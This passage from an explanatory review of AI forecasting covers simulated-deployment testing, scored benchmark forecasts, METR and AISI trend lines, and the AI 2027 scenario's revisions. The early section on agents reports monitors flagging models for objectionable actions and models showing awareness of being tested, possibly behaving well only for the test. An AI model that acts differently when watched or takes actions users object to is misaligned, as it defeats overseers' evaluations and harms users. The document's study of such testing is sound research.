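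A better argument for the simulation is that it can reveal new problems, for which there is no previous rate. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have caught it before release. This is only one example, though, found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the method more cautiously, comparing simulations of the new and old models so that errors common to both cancel out. It predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. However, OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation so much. Like a benchmark trend, the method depends on measuring the same way each time.

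Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from these were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on a chatbot, though not necessarily on an agent.

### Agents and the rarest failures

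Replaying chats seems to avoid most of the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed chats as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Agents are harder to simulate because they may make hundreds of requests to files, programs and websites that have since changed. OpenAI uses another model to imitate the responses to these requests, giving it a copy of the original code and records of past requests.

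Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks this way. Monitors flagged Astra 34 times for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, more than three times Sol's 2.8%. When several models did the original work, the rate was 0.76%. After OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer of these flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra was only behaving well for the test, but it could have been aware of the test without showing it in its reasoning.

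Neither model received a flag at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. With no cases in 54,218 tasks, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about one in 18,000. OpenAI says its chat simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

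Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause problems, then correcting for the skewed sample. Developers could also estimate elicitation probabilities for the replayed conversations and use the power law from Jones and colleagues to extrapolate from them. This would base the forecast on realistic queries and account for failures too rare to appear in the sample. Developers would need to sample many replies to each conversation instead of one, and the forecast would still miss failures that arise only when a new model's abilities lead people to use it in new ways.

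## How do forecasters state their assumptions, and how have past projections done?

OpenAI could score its simulated-deployment forecasts because it had written down a predicted rate for each kind of misbehaviour and later measured the actual rate. Few people have tested forecasts of AI progress this way. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, along with the lack of independent tests of its most influential models. Where forecasts have been scored, people have often predicted benchmark results fairly well a year ahead, and their large errors have mostly been underestimates. They have done worse at predicting AI's effects in the world.

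### Forecasting from every past date

Farmer and Lafond tested their method for forecasting technology costs much more thoroughly than anyone has tested AI forecasts. From each past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the five preceding yearly changes, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

An error in the cost of transistors isn't directly comparable with one in the cost of beer, because transistor costs change much faster. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by K, their estimate of that technology's typical yearly shock. If costs follow a random walk with drift, the average squared error is then the same for every technology:

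average of (error / K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to make the forecast. The first factor allows for the fact that K is itself an estimate. METR's time-horizon series, which runs from 2019 to 2026, contains seven yearly changes, while Farmer and Lafond had 33 for solar panels. The formula gives these typical errors, in multiples of K:

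| Years ahead | 7 yearly changes | 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.7 |

Measuring AI more often would reduce only part of the error. Dividing the same seven years into 28 quarters lowers the first factor from 1.5 to 1.08, because more observations give a better estimate of K. The rest of the error doesn't change, because the estimated slope of a random walk depends only on the first and last points of the series, so a forecaster has to wait for a longer series to improve it.

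A short series also allows few tests of a forecasting method. If each forecast requires five past yearly changes, a series of eight yearly values allows only three forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Farmer and Lafond made thousands of such forecasts by pooling data across technologies, assuming that all of them follow the same kind of random process.

The pooled squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, apparently because a good year tends to be followed by another. The formula fitted well once Farmer and Lafond assumed that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. If AI progress behaves the same way, two or three fast years are weaker evidence of a lasting change than if each year were independent.

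Farmer and Lafond also tested stationarity directly. Their forecast errors shrank as they used more history, up to 16 years, by roughly as much as constant growth rates would imply. If growth rates had changed often, a short history would have worked best because older data would have been misleading.

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were less predictable, which is discouraging for AI forecasts. DNA sequencing, the fastest improver, became about 57% cheaper in an average year, but the yearly change typically differed from that average by a factor of 2.3. The method may also look somewhat better than it is, because they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster at an earlier date couldn't have known which ones to drop.

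### A forecasting contest in 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for one of the first scored forecasts of AI benchmarks. In August 2021, his research group asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasters gave probability distributions and competed for a $5,000 prize on each question.

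Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. Forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%, about what they had predicted for 2025. On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasts. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate manipulation.

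The size of the MATH error was partly due to chance. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, and the previous record was about 7%. Had it come out a day later, the same forecast would have been slightly too high. Hypermind's software also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, which may have made some of them look overconfident. But the Samotsvety group, which Steinhardt paid separately and which had no such limit, put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

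Forecasters did better the next year, though not on every platform. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU.

Steinhardt also looked at XPT, a 2022 tournament that asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on general questions) about scores in 2024. The superforecasters' first forecast for MATH gave a 5% chance of a score above 55%, but the best score had reached 69.6% by June 2023. The experts did better, which Steinhardt thought was partly because they had heard about the jump to 50% in time to account for it. Experts' formal forecasts also seemed better than the informal guesses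 he had heard from them a year earlier.

Steinhardt scored his numerical forecasts and also checked the reasoning behind them. He had written down where he expected improvements to come from, and found that he had identified most of the sources but forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. This kind of check is valuable when there are few forecasts to score, because a forecaster whose reasoning was wrong is unlikely to keep predicting well.

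Even these questions were open to interpretation. When GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running code, a commenter asked Steinhardt why that didn't count, since nothing in the Metaculus question ruled it out. The reply was that the question's designers had assumed no calculators, a restriction someone had stated in a comment on another question.

### Agent benchmarks in 2025

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting scores before choosing one. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and tested it on the next, then repeated this with more data. Fitting a curve directly from release date to score gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points for the best models. Predicting a general measure of ability first and converting it into a score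 reduced the error to 8.2 or 9.5 points, depending on the measure.

For their real forecasts they used the second of these measures, a model's Elo rating, because it was available for nearly every leading model. Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The forecast has two steps:

Elo = c × date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

where σ is the S-shaped function from the ECI's formula, and c, d, e and f are constants.

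At around the same time, an organisation called AI Digest asked 421 people to predict scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results, which can also serve to check the formula's forecasts for January 2026:

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
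| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts. The 1.13 score covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, so it isn't fully comparable with the forecasts.

The formula's forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which is within its usual error, and 16 points too low on Cybench, which is well outside it. Its largest miss was probably on RE-Bench, where Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to reach the expert level around December 2026. AI reached it earlier, but still within their 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033. Because that interval spans almost eight years, it is hard to prove wrong and has limited use for planning.

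Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because most of their data came from models that predate reasoning training. That fits the misses on Cybench and RE-Bench but not the one on SWE-bench Verified. Their curve for that benchmark assumed that a model could reach 100%, but OpenAI's later audit found serious defects in many of the problems, which suggests a lower ceiling. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were the cause, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10% and the many models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems. The cause is still unsettled.

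Excluding OSWorld, the survey's median was close on three of the five benchmarks, and its worst error was again on Cybench. Epoch AI found from the forecasters' explanations that some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and that many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. Forecasters can't predict that kind of company behaviour by extending a trend line.

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that models with a simple harness would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. This forecast is harder to check because published scores often come from harnesses that developers have tuned to the benchmark. A fair test would require running the original harness on newer models.

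### Trends that models outran

METR's long-run trend is a simpler case because anyone could extend it. When METR published it in March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, that would grow to about 3.3 hours in a year. Roughly a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by about half. Raising the projection by the same proportion gives 5 hours, the bottom of the interval. METR had mentioned that growth might have been faster since 2024, but a reader who used the long-run rate would have been much too cautious.

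The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with its tests of hacking ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

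Before those two models arrived, the February estimate looked robust, because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. But this kind of test only checks whether the fit to past data depends on a single point, so it can't show whether the next model will follow the line.

The tasks were almost too easy for the two models, which makes it hard to tell how far they exceeded the trend. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

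### Scores and effects

Forecasters in the AI Digest survey did worse on questions about the world outside benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date, and a better estimate was $6.4 billion. Applying their implied growth of 3.4-fold to the better estimate gives about $22 billion, so roughly half of the error, in proportional terms, came from the starting figure and half from underestimating growth.

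Forecasters made the opposite mistake about public opinion, overestimating the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been around 0.4%. They expected it to reach 2% by the end of 2025, but it was about 0.6%.

The remaining questions were about the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its models. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise to "high", and it did. They gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would increase and a 65% chance that the level for model autonomy would, and both did. Nobody could score the fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI stopped using that category.

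These forecasts were partly about institutions. Revenue depends on customers and prices, public concern depends on what else worries people, and a risk level depends on a company's judgement and its current rulebook. Epoch AI points out that forecasters also had less data to extrapolate. Forecasters can be right about scores and still overestimate or underestimate their effects, and this group made both errors.

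Good forecasts of scores also don't validate a forecaster's longer-term views, because people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much they matter. In the survey, respondents who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

A forecast can be hard to score even after the event seems to have happened. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra revisited her January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a series of news reports of AI proofs, she decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection she found the case more ambiguous.

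### What AI 2027 extrapolated

*AI 2027* is the best-known detailed forecast of rapid AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. In their scenario, AI agents fully automate coding and AI research in 2027, and research then speeds up until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

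The forecast behind the scenario drew on METR's time horizons and let progress speed up in two ways. AI systems could accelerate the research that improves them, and each doubling of the horizon could take less time than the last. The second assumption has a large effect. The following illustration starts from a one-hour horizon and a first doubling of four months:

| Each doubling takes | One-month tasks (160 hours) | One-year tasks (2,000 hours) | Tasks of any length |
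|---|---|---|---|
| The same time as the last | 29 months | 44 months | Never |
| 5% less time | 25 months | 34 months | 80 months |
| 10% less time | 22 months | 27 months | 40 months |

The last column exists because the doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If the first doubling takes d months and each is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many doublings take 10d months. This total doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a model that could handle only one-second tasks would reach tasks of any length in the same 40 months if its first doubling also took four months.

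This is a serious weakness in the curve, because a forecast of when AI will match people should depend on what AI can do now. A defender can reply that the shortening is meant to apply only above an hour or so, and that some acceleration is needed if AI is ever to handle tasks of any length, as METR argued in its note. The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged that people strongly disagree about how much acceleration to expect, and that this disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions".

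Other critics questioned whether AI capabilities would lead to the predicted effects. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing a report in The Guardian, quotes the risk-management expert Malcolm Murray as saying that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario and that real-world inertia would delay complete social change. Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario as fiction.

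### How its authors revised it

The title *AI 2027* is a poor guide to what its authors expected. The model they used at the time predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median forecast of 2030 because he distrusted the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which replaced it in December 2025, predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model, largely because its authors expected less help from AI before that point.

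Their forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An Automated Coder is an AI system so valuable that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method that doesn't use time horizons. It starts with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

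The projected date depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. With that starting value, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and moves the date to 2030. The evidence for the doubling time includes surveys at Anthropic in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise may come from using different respondents and a different type of average.

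Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less so than if the three estimates were independent, because the same people chose the parameters for all of them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and says that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own parameters.

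### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity they had predicted, they estimated how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning on schedule. They found an overall pace of about 65% and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

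The figure depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over categories, which they preferred, gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August, they dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, and changed how they estimated AI's effect on research, so the rise from 65% to 75% or more is not a clean measure of acceleration.

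Their clearest misses were again about effects and institutions. The scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but China had not done so. AI companies' security seemed weaker than the scenario described, at least against AI agents. Their largest numerical error was in predicting public concern about AI, though they suspected their chosen survey measured it poorly.

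This grading was possible because the forecasters had published specific numbers, and they deserve credit for reporting results that were unfavourable to them. But they also decided which predictions to count, so the grading would be more convincing if someone else had done it using rules fixed beforehand.

### The November update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast again because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they wrote on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development on purpose. They describe this milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching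 it before 2029.

They reasoned that if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively guessed, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI doesn't speed up research that much until five months later. METR had said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3, for which the same calculation gives about 1.2 or 2.6.

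Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. The evidence is a larger risk, because AI's effect on research is hard to observe and outsiders can't see most of METR's data. In August, this effect was among the measures furthest behind the scenario, and by November it was five months ahead. Some of that change may be real progress, but much of it must come from a new estimate. Other well-informed people were surprised too. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

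The targets have also changed, from a superhuman coder to an Automated Coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The first two are similar but not identical, and the third is a different milestone. Anyone who treats the dates as updates to a single forecast will misjudge how much the authors changed their minds.

### What would count as a failure?

A forecast's conditions determine what can prove it wrong. Someone who says that time horizons will reach a month by a certain date "if the trend continues" can't be wrong, because a miss would only show that the trend didn't continue. To make this a forecast, they must also say how likely the trend is to continue. AISI says its curve "is not a future prediction", but readers who plan around a 4.7-month doubling time are making a prediction themselves.

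The AI Futures Project's condition is harder to check. In its August update, the group acknowledged that it had not been clear about whether its earlier dates allowed for government intervention or other deliberate slowdowns, and that some members' assumptions had differed from what its documents implied. Its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts easier to interpret as claims about technology but harder to score. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 and shelved a model. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, the group and its critics could disagree about whether such pauses amounted to a substantial slowdown. The milestone also depends on a company's hypothetical preference, and no company is likely to dismiss its researchers just to reveal it.

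In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran XPT, instead gives dates that are conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving before 2100. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, which is half of 80%. A reader who takes 2050 as the experts' unconditional median will overestimate their confidence that AGI will arrive by that date.

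The institute defines AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Definitions like this can matter more than any disagreement about trends. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They add that rewording a definition without changing its meaning can move answers by 10 to 15 years.

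It will be decades before anyone can check the panel's median forecast of 2050, so its short-term forecasts are the only early test. The institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect the experts' next benchmark forecasts to be too low as well, but it is weaker evidence that 2050 is too late, because that date also depends on how benchmark scores relate to every kind of professional work.

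| Forecast | Main condition | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond's technology costs | The same random process continues | Too many costs outside the stated ranges |
| Steinhardt's contest | Rules about tools and training data | A score in the far tail of the forecast |
| Pimpale and colleagues' scores | No large extra gain from reasoning models | A score well below the forecast, or one well above it for another reason |
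| METR's trend, extended | No change in the trend | Nothing, unless the forecaster says how likely the condition is |
| AISI's cyber trend | Similar tasks and the same token limit | Nothing, because AISI makes no prediction |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AGI arrives before 2100 | For the dates, arrival at a time to which the panel gave very little probability |
| AI Futures Project's milestones | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | No milestone by a date the authors thought nearly certain, without a deliberate slowdown |
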